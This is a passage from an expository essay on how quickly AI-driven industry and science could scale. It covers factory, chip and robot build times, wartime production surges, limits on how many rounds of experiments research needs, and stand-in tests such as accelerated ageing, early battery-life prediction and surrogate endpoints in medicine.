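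The estimate is a poor guide to what happens later. A long build time delays the first extra factory, but companies can build many factories side by side. Today's growth depends partly on how much chipmakers choose to invest, and like turbine makers, they fear gluts. If they expected almost unlimited demand, they would start more factories and order more machines.

ASML's suppliers would have to expand first. If a supplier's new plant takes two years, assembling and installing a lithography machine takes nine months, and making the first wafers takes three months, the extra chips would arrive after three years, even if the chip factory were built in the meantime. After that, output could grow much faster than it does today. AI could also get more computing from the same number of wafers by designing better chips, and the only waits for a new design are for making its wafers, packaging the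 chips and testing them.

### Robot factories

Robots are easier to make than advanced chips. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) asked how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assumed that human engineers, managers and factory workers would run the expansion, and mostly left out robots that help build more robots.

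A new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China at best, and more typically 10 to 12. In most Western countries it would take two years or more. The best evidence for the six-to-nine-month figure is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months in 2019. Tesla had already worked out how to make the same car in California, and the local government helped it get permits quickly, so the eight months exclude much of the preparation. Western companies could save time by converting car plants. Ford converted one in Louisville, Kentucky, to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

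The factories would also need parts. Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of each component with the number in a typical robot. Relative to the number needed, the scarcest were precision reducers, gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid robot needs six, which limits production to 500,000 robots a year. Cycloidal reducers, another type, give the same limit, because the world makes two million a year and each robot needs four. This limit is about 30 times the 16,000 humanoids that companies made in 2025, but it assumes that robot makers could buy every reducer in the world.

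This is a limit on throughput, and it can rise. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, a thousand times looser than the nanometres of chip-making, and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10 to 30 times by 2030, enough for 5 million to 15 million humanoids a year. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot, which would lower the number of humanoids.

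Denain and Rivière used earlier surges in demand to see how much urgency alone can speed up production. They compared the annual production multiplier (one year's output divided by the previous year's) before and after each surge began. The last column divides the later multiplier by the earlier one.

| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
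| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière give a range of 1.4 to 2.2 for the most comparable cases, excluding rubber and drones. Synthetic rubber started from almost nothing, so even a modest new industry would produce a large multiplier. Excluding drones is harder to justify when the question is how fast robots could scale, since drones are robots. The low figure may reflect a worldwide total that includes countries far from the war.

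Output of four-legged robots doubles about every ten months, a multiplier of 2.3 a year. At the low end of the range, an acceleration of 1.4 raises the multiplier to 3.2 and shortens the doubling time to about seven months. At the high end, an acceleration of 2.2 raises it to 5.1 and shortens the doubling time to about five months. Denain and Rivière give a similar range of five to eight months.

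Denain and Rivière considered a surge in demand for humanoid robots at the end of 2027. Production of 1.5 million to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 seemed clearly achievable to them, and 5 million to 10 million seemed plausible. The past surges alone had suggested 10 million to 30 million, but they chose lower figures because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories and expanding the supply of reducers.

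Because people run everything in the study, its forecasts aren't an upper limit on what a very capable AI could do. Such an AI might design robots with fewer reducers or plan many factories at once. But it would start with the same factories and supply of parts, so the first months would probably look much like those in the study.

### Liberty ships and a 122-day data centre

The United States built 2,710 Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, during the Second World War. The first, the *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days from the laying of its keel to delivery in December 1941. Later in the war, ships took about 42 days on average. In November 1942 a shipyard in Richmond, California, launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying its keel and had it ready for service about three days later.

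The shipyards got faster mainly by doing less of the work on the slipway, where they put the hull together. Workers built large sections of the ship elsewhere in the yard, and cranes lifted them into place. Crews worked day and night. Welding replaced most of the riveting, partly because new workers could learn it more quickly. The government also chose a simple design based on a British ship. It used an old-fashioned steam engine that many companies could make, because modern turbines were scarce.

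The record was possible largely because the yard had planned the *Robert E. Peary* in detail and assembled unusually large sections before it laid the keel, when timing began. It did this for publicity and never routinely built ships that fast. The average of 42 days is more informative, though it too leaves out the time for making steel, engines and many of the sections. Speed also had drawbacks. Cracks appeared in many hulls, and a few ships broke in two, because the steel became brittle in the cold and a crack could run from plate to plate across a welded hull.

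In 2024 the AI company xAI took 122 days to build a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with 100,000 of Nvidia's AI chips. It began training a model 19 days after the first racks of computers arrived. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a project of that size would normally take about three years of planning and another year to get the equipment working. Huang was praising a large customer, so the comparison may be generous, but few other data centres of that size had been built nearly as fast.

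xAI saved time by moving into an empty appliance factory, which already had walls, a roof and an industrial site around it. Crews again worked around the clock. The local grid couldn't supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in mobile gas turbines and later added large batteries. It ran some of the turbines before it had permits for them, which led to complaints about air pollution and to legal threats.

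The 122 days also exclude the months the chips spent in TSMC's factories and the suppliers' work assembling the racks. A company with money can repeat this as long as it finds other empty buildings, spare turbines and finished chips. If every company tried it at once, they would soon run out of all three and have to wait for new ones.

### Curing, drying and testing

Some steps would take time even with unlimited staff, no queues and no permits. Most have known substitutes.

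| Step | Typical time | Known substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete reaches its rated strength | About 28 days | Heat-cured parts from a factory, rapid-setting cement, steel frames |
| Soft ground settles under a heavy load | Months to more than a year | Drains that let water out faster, piles down to firm ground |
| A new furnace lining cures and dries | Days to a few weeks | Blocks that a supplier has already dried or fired |
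| Insulation in a large transformer dries | Several days | Hot solvent vapour, or a transformer without oil for smaller sizes |
| A new chip passes its reliability test | 1,000 hours, or about six weeks | A hotter test, or production at risk during the test |
| Engineers start up and adjust a heavy industrial plant | Weeks to months | Modules that the supplier tests before delivery |

The 28-day wait for concrete is partly a convention. Engineers rate concrete by its strength at 28 days, but it gains much of that strength in the first week, and builders usually continue well before day 28. In a ten-storey building where each floor needs a week before it can carry the next, hardening takes at least ten weeks. Factory-made concrete parts can be ready to lift within a day of casting, and the factory can make them while the crew prepares the site. Some rapid-setting cements are strong enough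 for traffic within hours, but they cost more and leave less time to work with the wet mix.

Furnaces for metal, glass or cement need a lining that survives extreme heat. A lining poured on site holds water, which can turn to steam and burst the lining if heated too quickly, so workers raise the temperature in stages over several days. Building the lining from dried blocks avoids most of that wait, although the joints still need care. Some brick structures need slow heating even when dry. A new bank of coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, can take two to three months to heat because its silica bricks expand and would crack if heated too quickly.

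Engineers already shorten the reliability test for chips by running them at about 125°C so that they wear out sooner. With typical values in the standard formula for failures caused by heat, 1,000 hours at that temperature correspond to about nine years at 55°C. By the same formula, 300 hours at 150°C, or less than two weeks, would be equivalent. But a hotter test may cause failures that would never happen in normal use, or damage the packaging around the chip. Companies can also start production before the test ends and accept that they may have to scrap what they have made.

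Of these steps, starting up a new plant is the hardest to shorten by changing materials. Engineers start the systems one at a time, and one fault can hide the next, as in the debugging Brooks described. Reusing a design shortens startup a great deal because the engineers have already met most of its faults. Better sensors and faster diagnosis would also help, but a furnace still needs time to heat up and cool down between attempts.

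For an ordinary plant on firm ground, the physical waits might total a little over three months: four weeks for the concrete foundations, two for a furnace lining and eight for start-up. That excludes digging, lifting, welding and wiring, which also take time because only so many people fit on a site. Tesla's eight months in Shanghai included both the work and the waiting. The large Indian projects that Fernandes and Rigato studied took a median of 2.5 years.

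## How many rounds of experiment are needed

A company building a chemical plant can list most of the steps before it starts, but a research team often can't, because the results of one round of experiments determine what to test in the next. The length of a round may be hard to reduce, but the number of rounds depends on what the researchers already know, how well they choose their tests, and how many tests they can run at once.

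### What one test can settle

Suppose N explanations for an effect are still possible and exactly one of them is right. A test with m possible outcomes divides the explanations into at most m groups, and its result leaves one group standing. A series of k tests can produce at most m^k different sets of results, so it can always pick out the right explanation only if m^k is at least N. The minimum number of tests is therefore:

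k ≥ log N / log m

Finding the correct explanation among a million takes at least 20 yes-or-no tests, because 2^20 is just over a million. If each test has ten possible outcomes, it takes at least six. These minimums assume that every test divides the remaining explanations evenly. A team that checked one explanation at a time might need 999,999 tests.

Reasoning helps by lowering N, the number of possible explanations. Suppose a team starts with a million explanations and rules out 99.9 percent of them by carefully studying existing data. A thousand remain, and ten yes-or-no tests are enough to choose among them, half the twenty needed for a million. The team could avoid testing altogether only by ruling out all but one explanation.

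Reasoning can also show that one explanation is much more likely than the rest. Suppose a team gives one explanation a 90 percent chance and spreads the other 10 percent evenly over a thousand alternatives. If it tests the favourite first, it can stop there nine times out of ten. Otherwise it needs ten more tests, for a total of eleven. The average is two tests, compared with about ten if all 1,001 explanations were equally likely.

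The formula gives a minimum number of tests, and several tests can share a round if none of them depends on another's result. Suppose one of a million blood samples contains a virus, and a laboratory can test mixtures of samples. The laboratory gives each sample a different 20-digit binary number. The first mixture contains every sample whose first digit is 1, the second contains every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each result gives one digit of the infected sample's number, 1 if positive and 0 if negative, so 20 tests on the same day identify it. Running the tests in parallel takes one round instead of 20, with no extra tests. A real laboratory could not detect one infected sample among half a million others, but the method works for smaller groups.

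### What Einstein got from old data

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as their main example of thought replacing experiment. The theory predicts that the Sun bends passing starlight, which British astronomers checked during the solar eclipse of May 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the theory went eight years without a test on new data, but that careful thinkers already had enough evidence to accept it.

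Much of that evidence came from Mercury. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the planet's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The difference is about 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In November 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity gives this figure with no adjustable constants.

The eight years are counted from 1911, when Einstein published an earlier prediction based on an incomplete theory. *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019) explains that this prediction was half the final one, which was 1.75 arcseconds for light grazing the Sun. Counted from the finished theory, the wait for a test was three and a half years.

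The correction supports Yudkowsky and Soares in one way, because Einstein doubled his prediction without any new measurement of starlight. Astronomers had tried to measure the bending at eclipses in 1912 and 1914, but bad weather prevented it. The correction also shows the risk of skipping the test, since anyone who relied on Einstein's best reasoning in 1911 would have used a figure that was half the correct value.

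The eclipse measurements had to distinguish between three possibilities: no bending, the half value of about 0.87 arcseconds, and the full 1.75. The best photographs, from a four-inch telescope at Sobral in Brazil, gave 1.98 ± 0.12, according to *The 1919 eclipse results which verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (2020). That is above the full value by about twice the stated error, and above the half value by more than nine times the stated error. A second telescope at Sobral produced distorted images, which gave either 0.93 or 1.52 depending on the cause of the distortion. A team on the island of Príncipe got only two good photographs.

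The best measurement was good enough to choose among the three, but not to show the precise agreement with Einstein that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Some historians have suspected that Arthur Eddington, who led the Príncipe team and favoured Einstein's theory, threw out the data that disagreed with it. *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007) argues that bias did not drive the decision to exclude those data and that the observations did rule out the half value. Frank Dyson, who directed the analysis of the Sobral photographs, did not share Eddington's preference.

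Before the eclipse, how much the match with Mercury should have counted depended on how many rival theories seemed possible. Suppose a wrong theory had a one-in-fifty chance of landing so close to 43 arcseconds. The match would multiply the odds in favour of general relativity by fifty. Someone who started at 1 to 10 would move to 5 to 1, while someone who started at 1 to 1,000 would still think the theory was probably wrong.

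Yudkowsky and Soares see the demand for new observations as a safeguard that people need because they are prone to hindsight and to adjusting theories until they fit. Einstein did know in advance what figure his theory had to match for Mercury's orbit, and he abandoned an earlier version partly because it gave only 18 arcseconds. A reasoner who kept a record of every rejected version could correct for this kind of fitting, and might need fewer new tests than human scientists.

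The more serious objection is that people remember general relativity because it turned out to be right. Urbain Le Verrier, who discovered the problem with Mercury's orbit, had earlier explained an irregularity in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he calculated it would be. He then explained Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, Vulcan, which astronomers sought for decades but which doesn't exist. He reasoned from old data in the same way both times, and only new observations showed that he was right about Neptune and wrong about Vulcan. To measure how well reasoning replaces tests, one would have to collect theories that fitted the old data before anyone tested them, and count how many passed the tests.

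### Searching with many tests at once

Suppose engineers want to find the load at which a new material breaks, to within one step on a million-step scale. Each test uses a fresh sample and shows whether that sample breaks at a chosen load. If they run one test per round, starting in the middle and halving the remaining range each time, they need 20 rounds.

With nine tests per round, they can space the loads evenly and divide the range into ten parts. The results show which part contains the breaking point, and the next round divides that part into ten. With p tests per round and N possible positions, the number of rounds is:

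rounds = log N / log(p + 1), rounded up

| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Rounds if reasoning first narrows the range to 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 | 3 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 | 2 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 | 1 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 | 1 |

The first step down the table saves 14 rounds with 34 extra tests. The next 243 tests save three rounds, and the 1,701 after that save one. Going from two rounds to one takes almost a million more tests. The time-cost curve is steep, like the one for Scherer's independent approaches, although here every result helps to choose the next tests.

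The last column shows that reasoning and parallel testing can replace each other. Narrowing the range a thousandfold by reasoning saves ten rounds for engineers who test one sample at a time, but only one round for those who test 99 or 999 at a time. If each round takes a month, these savings are ten months and one month.

Unreliable tests do not necessarily require more rounds. If each test gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, the engineers can run each test 15 times in the same round and take the majority result. With 99 loads per round, the search then uses 4,455 tests instead of 297, but it still takes three rounds, and the chance of an error is at most about 1 percent.

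Parallel tests help less here than they did with the blood samples because each test shows only whether the breaking point is above or below one load. Twenty such tests divide the range into 21 parts, while 20 well-chosen mixtures can distinguish a million samples. A better kind of test can therefore save more rounds than a larger number of ordinary tests.

### Choosing between treatments in a few batches

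Doctors comparing two treatments want to find the better one, but they also want to give the worse one to as few patients as possible. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler with several machines has to keep playing to learn which pays best. The usual measure of failure is regret, here the expected number of cures lost compared with giving everyone the better treatment.

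If the doctors see each patient's result before treating the next, the worst-case regret of the best possible method grows as √T, where T is the number of patients. Real trials treat patients in groups, or batches. *Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2016) calculates how much the doctors lose by seeing results only at the end of each batch. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

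| Number of batches | Worst-case regret grows as | With T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 10,000 |
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 464 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | 193 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 136 |
| 5 | T^(16/31) | 116 |
| One patient at a time | T^(1/2) | 100 |

Treating 10,000 patients in five batches works almost as well as making a separate decision for each patient. In general, about log log T batches are enough to match the rate of fully sequential learning, where T is the number of patients. Squaring the number of patients, from 10,000 to 100 million, adds only one batch.

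In this method, doctors give each treatment to half of the first batch. If one treatment is clearly better, everyone afterwards gets it. If not, the doctors split the next batch the same way. In the final batch, they give everyone whichever treatment has done better so far.

A few batches are enough because large differences between treatments show up early and small ones do less harm while undetected. With 10,000 patients and three batches, the first batch has about 190 patients and the second about 2,500. If one treatment cures 30 percentage points more patients than the other, the difference will almost certainly be clear after the first batch, when about 29 patients will have missed a cure because they got the worse treatment. A six-point difference probably won't be clear by then, but it usually will be after the second batch, when about 80 patients will have missed a cure. Each batch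 can be much larger than the one before because any difference still undetected must be fairly small.

Perchet and colleagues compared their method with UCB2, a standard method that updates its choices much more often. In a study that measures infections six months after treatment, their method would take a year and a half, while UCB2 could need as many as 56 batches, or 28 years. UCB2 usually had lower regret in their simulations, but with normally distributed results and 10,000 to 40,000 patients, their method did better with five batches than UCB2 did with roughly 50.

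*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to any number of treatments. More treatments raise the regret, but the number of batches still only has to grow as log log T. The paper also proves that no method can match the sequential rate with substantially fewer batches. Choosing the size of each batch after seeing earlier results hardly helps.

The result depends on judging a method by its worst case. Under a stricter standard, a method must do nearly as well as sequential learning whatever the difference between the treatments, including when it is large and easy to see, and this takes about log T batches. For a million patients, log log T is about four and log T is about 14, again leaving out constants, so even the stricter standard requires very few batches compared with a million separate decisions.

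### When each round reveals only the next step

A very different result comes from convex optimisation, the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The height might represent the cost of a chemical process, and the n dimensions might represent the n settings a chemist can adjust. In the non-smooth version, the surface can have sharp creases. Each query gives the height and slope at one point.

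Gradient descent, the standard method, makes one query per round and steps downhill. After r rounds, its remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/√r, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. This rate doesn't show whether making thousands of queries per round would reduce the number of rounds needed.

In *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (2018), Balkanski and Singer proved that this fails for some surfaces. Even with n^2 or n^10 queries per round, or any other fixed power of n, no method improves on the 1/√r rate until the number of rounds reaches about n^(1/3). Arkadi Nemirovski had proved a similar result in 1994 for a search region of a different shape. In *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (2019), Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues raised the threshold to about √n, beyond which parallel queries do help.

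The proofs build a surface from a series of hidden directions. Its height at any point is the largest of several terms, each of which depends on how far the point lies along one of the directions. The later terms start slightly lower, so the earlier ones hide them. A query reveals only the direction that the largest term depends on. To find the fifth direction, a method has to move far enough along the first four to bring their terms below the fifth.

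Guessing the later directions doesn't work, because in a space with many dimensions almost every guess is nearly at right angles to the hidden direction. With a million dimensions, a random guess typically has only 0.1 percent of its length along that direction, and the best of a million guesses has about 0.5 percent. That is too little to make a later term larger than the earlier ones, so all the queries in a round reveal the same next direction.

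Diakonikolas and Guzmán (2018), in *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization*, found similar limits for many smooth surfaces and for other ways of measuring distance. A method could escape these limits only if the number of queries per round grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. It could then cover the whole region with a grid and pick the lowest point. A grid with ten values for each setting needs 1,000 points for three settings, a million for six and 10^20 for twenty.

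Parallel queries can greatly reduce the number of rounds when the search has to be very precise. *Closing the Computational-Query Depth Gap in Parallel Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Jambulapati, Sidford and Tian, 2024) summarises when they are known to do so. For a million dimensions and an error of 0.001, gradient descent takes about a million rounds and the best parallel methods take about 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For an error of 0.1, gradient descent takes about 100 rounds, and parallel queries do not improve the rate.

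Liu (2026), in *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization*, found both kinds of behaviour in a single problem, the search for a nearly flat point on a surface that can have creases and several valleys. In one dimension, where the surface is a curve, the number of rounds grows as log Q / log(P + 1), as in the search for the breaking load. Here P is the number of queries per round and Q measures the difficulty of the task. In enough dimensions, parallel queries give no such gain. Doubling the precision then takes 16 times as many rounds, while in one dimension it adds only a few.

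Liu's limits hold even with unlimited computation between rounds, so a perfect reasoner could not beat them by thinking longer about the same results. It could do better only by knowing something about the surface in advance.

### What laboratory research resembles

These cases differ in whether researchers can list the useful tests before they see any results. The engineers can test any load at any time, and the doctors know both treatments from the start, so their results only show which loads or treatments to concentrate on. On the hard surfaces, the useful next query depends on a direction that nobody can guess, and there are far too many possible directions to try them all.

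Much laboratory work lies between these extremes: it proceeds in steps, and each result narrows the next step to a manageable number of options. Suppose a project has 12 steps, and each step has ten possible results that call for different versions of the next. Running the steps one at a time takes 12 rounds and 12 experiments. The team could instead run the first step together with all ten versions of the second and all 100 versions of the third. That completes three steps in one round with 111 experiments, so the whole project takes four rounds and 444 experiments.

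With better reasoning, guessing ahead takes far fewer experiments. If the team can narrow each step to two plausible results, 63 experiments cover six steps, and the project takes two rounds and 126 experiments. Reasoning and parallel work then make each other more useful, whereas in the search for the breaking load each made the other less useful. Guessing ahead fails if a step needs the physical product of the previous one, such as a grown animal or a purified protein that nobody has made yet.

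The optimisation results are a weak guide to ordinary laboratories because they concern the worst surfaces that mathematicians could construct, in very many dimensions. Balkanski and Singer give a limit on how small the error can get after r rounds. For a process with 100 settings, that limit rules out nothing, even after one round, and with a million settings it stops applying after about ten rounds. Liu's proof needs even more dimensions, up to roughly the fourteenth power of the required precision. Chemical reactions aren't designed to be hard to optimise, and often only a few of their settings matter much.

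The bandit result has the opposite weakness, because its list of treatments never changes. It fits the late stages of research, when a team is choosing the best of a set of candidates. In early research, the main result of a round may be an idea for a treatment that was not on the list. The formula for the minimum number of tests has the same weakness, since it assumes that the right explanation is among the N. When a rubber gasket ruined the experiments in Sam Rodriques's laboratory, testing the usual causes could not have identified it, because someone first had to think of the gasket as a possible cause.

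The GPT-5 experiments at Ginkgo Bioworks and the aptamer project used a few large rounds. In both projects, the researchers already knew which ingredients or building blocks they could vary and had a quick way to measure success. Both projects were therefore more like the search for a breaking load than the search of a surface with hidden directions. Neither shows how many rounds it would take to discover why a disease occurs.

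### A simulation of choosing what to test

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, used a simulation to study how much discovery speeds up when an agent chooses better which hypotheses to test. The agent faces 100 hypotheses that might improve its technology, plus up to 900 that never will. It can test some hypotheses only after confirming others, just as a chemist can't study a compound before finding a way to make it. A successful test raises the agent's score and may make new hypotheses testable, while a failed test only uses up time.

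Intelligence in this model is skill at choosing. With probability β, the agent picks the available hypothesis that would help most. Otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the available hypotheses would help, the chance that its next test succeeds is:

β + (1 − β)r

If half the hypotheses would help, an agent with β = 0.9 has a 95 percent chance of choosing one that helps, and an agent with β = 0.1 has a 55 percent chance, so the better chooser is only 1.7 times as fast. If one in ten would help, it is 4.8 times as fast. As good hypotheses become very rare, the advantage approaches 0.9/0.1, or nine times. This ratio between the two agents' skill is Luuk's ceiling on the speed-up.

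Luuk ran the simulation with fast tests that took one unit of time and slow tests that took 100. The fast tests stand for work on computers and the slow ones for physical experiments. The table gives the average time until an agent had made all the improvements it could find.

| Chance of deliberately picking the best hypothesis (β) | Time with fast tests | Time with slow tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 percent | 814 | 80,626 |
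| 0.9 percent | 575 | 54,272 |
| 10 percent | 90.3 | 8,753 |
| 90 percent | 10.5 | 979 |
| 100 percent | 9.4 | 902 |

Raising β from 10 to 90 percent made the agent 8.9 times as fast with slow tests, close to the maximum of nine. Going from 90 percent to perfect choice saved only another 8 percent, because few tests were failing by then.

Even the perfect chooser needed 902 units with slow tests and 9.4 with fast ones. This gap comes mostly from the assumption that a slow test takes 100 times as long, since the chooser needed about nine tests in either case. More informatively, good judgement removed nearly all the failed tests but not the successful ones. The remaining tests correspond to the "irreducible" number of experiments that Amodei expects even a very capable AI to need.

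In another pair of simulations, the agents started out knowing 70 percent of the hypotheses. With no useless hypotheses, the agent with β = 0.9 was only 1.8 times as fast as the one with β = 0.1. With three useless hypotheses for every real one, it was 7.5 times as fast. The stronger agent's time rose only from 12.2 units to 13.1, while the weaker agent's rose from 22 to 98. A large speed-up can therefore mean that the slower researcher was wasting a lot of time, even if the faster one is no quicker than before.

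The minimum of nine tests depends on the agent testing one hypothesis at a time. Parallel tests could shorten the simulated project, although Luuk argues that parallel work often can't shorten the wait for a decisive experiment. Luuk assumes that about 5 percent of hypotheses succeed when tests are slow. An agent that picked 50 of them at random and tested them together would have a 92 percent chance of at least one success per round, compared with 90.5 percent for an agent that picks a single hypothesis with β = 0.9. Enough laboratories could make up for poor judgement, but they would have to run many more tests.

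With unlimited parallel tests, the minimum number of rounds would depend on how many of the nine successes had to come one after another. If each depended on the one before, the project would still take about 900 units. If they formed three separate chains of three, it could take 300, and if none depended on another, 100. These figures assume that the improvements don't interfere with one another, but in Luuk's model they sometimes do.

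In the model, each test also gives only a yes or a no about one hypothesis. Luuk argues that richer results would add little, because a perfect chooser already wastes almost no tests. But a perfect chooser needs nine tests partly because no test in the model can settle more than one hypothesis, whereas a better-designed test can settle several at once, as the mixed blood samples show.

Luuk assumes that the duration of a test is fixed and calls this the model's strongest commitment, but accepts that a new method could make later tests much quicker. If a slow test took 10 units of time instead of 100, the perfect chooser would finish in about 90 units, which is a larger gain than the weaker agent got from raising β from 10 to 90 percent.

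## Replacing slow experiments with faster tests and simulation

Many experiments are slow because researchers wait for the event they care about, such as a part wearing out or a patient dying. They can shorten the wait with a stand-in test, which uses a quicker measurement to predict the slow result. They can also calculate the result with a simulation, or sometimes speed up the original measurement with a better instrument.

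### Ageing products in an oven

Heat speeds up chemical reactions. In 1889 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius proposed a formula for how much:

k = A × e^(−E/(k_B × T))

Here k is the speed of the reaction, T is the temperature in kelvins, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10^−5 electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. E is the activation energy, the barrier that molecules have to get over to react, and A is a constant for each reaction. If a product fails once a reaction has gone a certain distance, its lifetime is proportional to 1/k. Dividing the speed at the test temperature by the speed in normal use removes A and gives the acceleration factor:

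AF = e^[(E/k_B) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Suppose the activation energy E is 0.7 eV, a product normally works at 25°C (298.15 K), and engineers test it at 85°C (358.15 K). The Arrhenius acceleration factor is then e^4.565, or about 96, so the test reproduces ten years of ageing in about 38 days.

| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Time to imitate ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 eV | 26 | 140 days |
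| 0.7 eV | 96 | 38 days |
| 0.9 eV | 354 | 10 days |

If the engineers assume an activation energy of 0.7 eV and the true value is 0.5 eV, their 38-day test simulates only 2.7 years. They can measure it by testing at two temperatures. If parts last 38 days at 85°C and 11.5 days at 105°C, the formula gives 0.7 eV.

A second way of failing is harder to allow for. Suppose the product also has a seal that degrades through a reaction with an activation energy of 0.3 eV and fails after five years at 25°C. Heating to 85°C speeds up this reaction only sevenfold, so the seal would last more than eight months in the oven. The product would pass the 38-day test and then fail halfway through its promised life. A plastic part that softens at 80°C would cause the opposite mistake, because the test would reject a product that works well at room temperature. Engineers can check for such mistakes by comparing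 parts that failed in the oven with parts that failed in normal use, but no parts of a new product have failed in normal use yet.

### Predicting a battery's life from its first cycles

A rechargeable battery can last for hundreds or thousands of charge cycles, so a full life test is slow. Severson, Attia and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation*, looked for early signs of how long a battery would last. They ran 124 commercial lithium-ion cells under 72 fast-charging conditions until each could hold only 80 percent of its nominal charge, which took between 150 and 2,300 cycles.

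A cell's early capacity was a poor predictor of its lifespan. In 81 percent of the cells, capacity was slightly higher after 100 cycles than at the start. Voltage during discharge was a better predictor. Severson and colleagues compared each cell's discharge curves at cycles 10 and 100 and calculated how unevenly the curve had shifted. Cells with a more uneven shift wore out sooner. A likely reason is that the negative electrode starts out larger than necessary, so part of it can wear away without reducing the cell's capacity. Once too little of the electrode remains, capacity falls quickly.

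A model using only this number predicted cycle life with an average error of about 11 percent in 40 cells that the team tested after building the model. Guessing the average life for each of those cells would have given an error of about 36 percent. The best models in *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation* had an error of 9.1 percent using data from the first 100 cycles. With data from only five cycles, a model sorted cells into short-lived and long-lived groups with an error of 4.9 percent.

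In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020) used early prediction to search 224 protocols for charging a battery in ten minutes. After each batch, an algorithm chose the next protocols to test, balancing those that looked good against those whose performance was still uncertain. The search took 16 days. According to Stanford, which offers the technology for licensing, 48 cells ran in parallel and the usual process takes 560 days.

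The 560 days are a generous baseline. According to *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for battery lifetime early prediction* (2022), cells of this kind lasted 26 days on average in these experiments. Testing each of the 224 protocols once, with 48 cells at a time, would take about four months, so the 560-day figure must allow for repeated tests or longer-lived cells. Finishing in 16 days instead of four months is still a large saving. Most of it came from stopping at 100 cycles, about an eighth of the average life, and the rest from testing fewer protocols.

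Later studies extended the method to other batteries. *Predicting Battery Lifetime Under Varying Usage Conditions from Early Aging Data* (2023) cites accurate early predictions for six other cathode chemistries. The hardest test so far is probably in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (2025), by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues. They trained a model on public data from small cylindrical cells to predict the lives of 123 much larger flat cells, with eight combinations of materials and design. The model used data from the first 50 cycles of about half the cells, and predicted the lives of the others from how they would be charged and discharged. The average error was 7.2 percent. The team estimated that the evaluation would take 33 days instead of 1,333. The battery maker Farasis funded the study and supplied the cells, according to the University of Michigan's *AI tool predicts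 battery cycle life with just a few days data* (2026).

All these predictions depend on earlier tests that ran to the end. Severson and colleagues trained their model on 41 cells that they had worn out. Zhang and colleagues ran no new life tests for training because other laboratories had already done them. A model could still mispredict the life of a battery that failed in some way absent from the old data. Batteries also age while they stand unused, and a cell that goes through its whole life in a month shows little of this aging compared with a car battery kept for ten years.

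### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of a patient's eventual outcome. In HIV trials, the amount of virus in the blood has worked well as a surrogate. Untreated HIV takes about ten years on average to cause AIDS, and early drug trials counted AIDS cases and deaths. In the 1990s, researchers pooled trials that had recorded both the amount of virus and patients' later outcomes, and found that drugs that lowered the virus also slowed the disease. The FDA then accepted virus measurements at 24 weeks for early approval and at 48 weeks for full approval.

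The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which the US government began in 1987, showed the best-known failure of a surrogate. After a heart attack, people with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so doctors prescribed them hoping to prevent deaths. The trial compared the two drugs with a placebo in about 1,500 patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

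The surrogate improved, but the death rate more than doubled. Extra beats are partly a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them doesn't repair the damage. The drugs probably also triggered other, more dangerous rhythms. A measurement can therefore predict death very well in untreated patients and still be useless for judging a treatment.

To find out whether they can judge treatments by a surrogate, researchers need trials that record both the surrogate and the slow outcome. Suppose five drugs of the same type have each had a five-year trial, and those that lowered some substance in the blood the most also saved the most lives. A six-month trial measuring that substance might then be enough for the sixth drug, which would save four and a half years, though no time was saved on the first five. A drug that lowers the substance in a new way may still need the long trial, because it could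 have a harmful effect that the others lacked.

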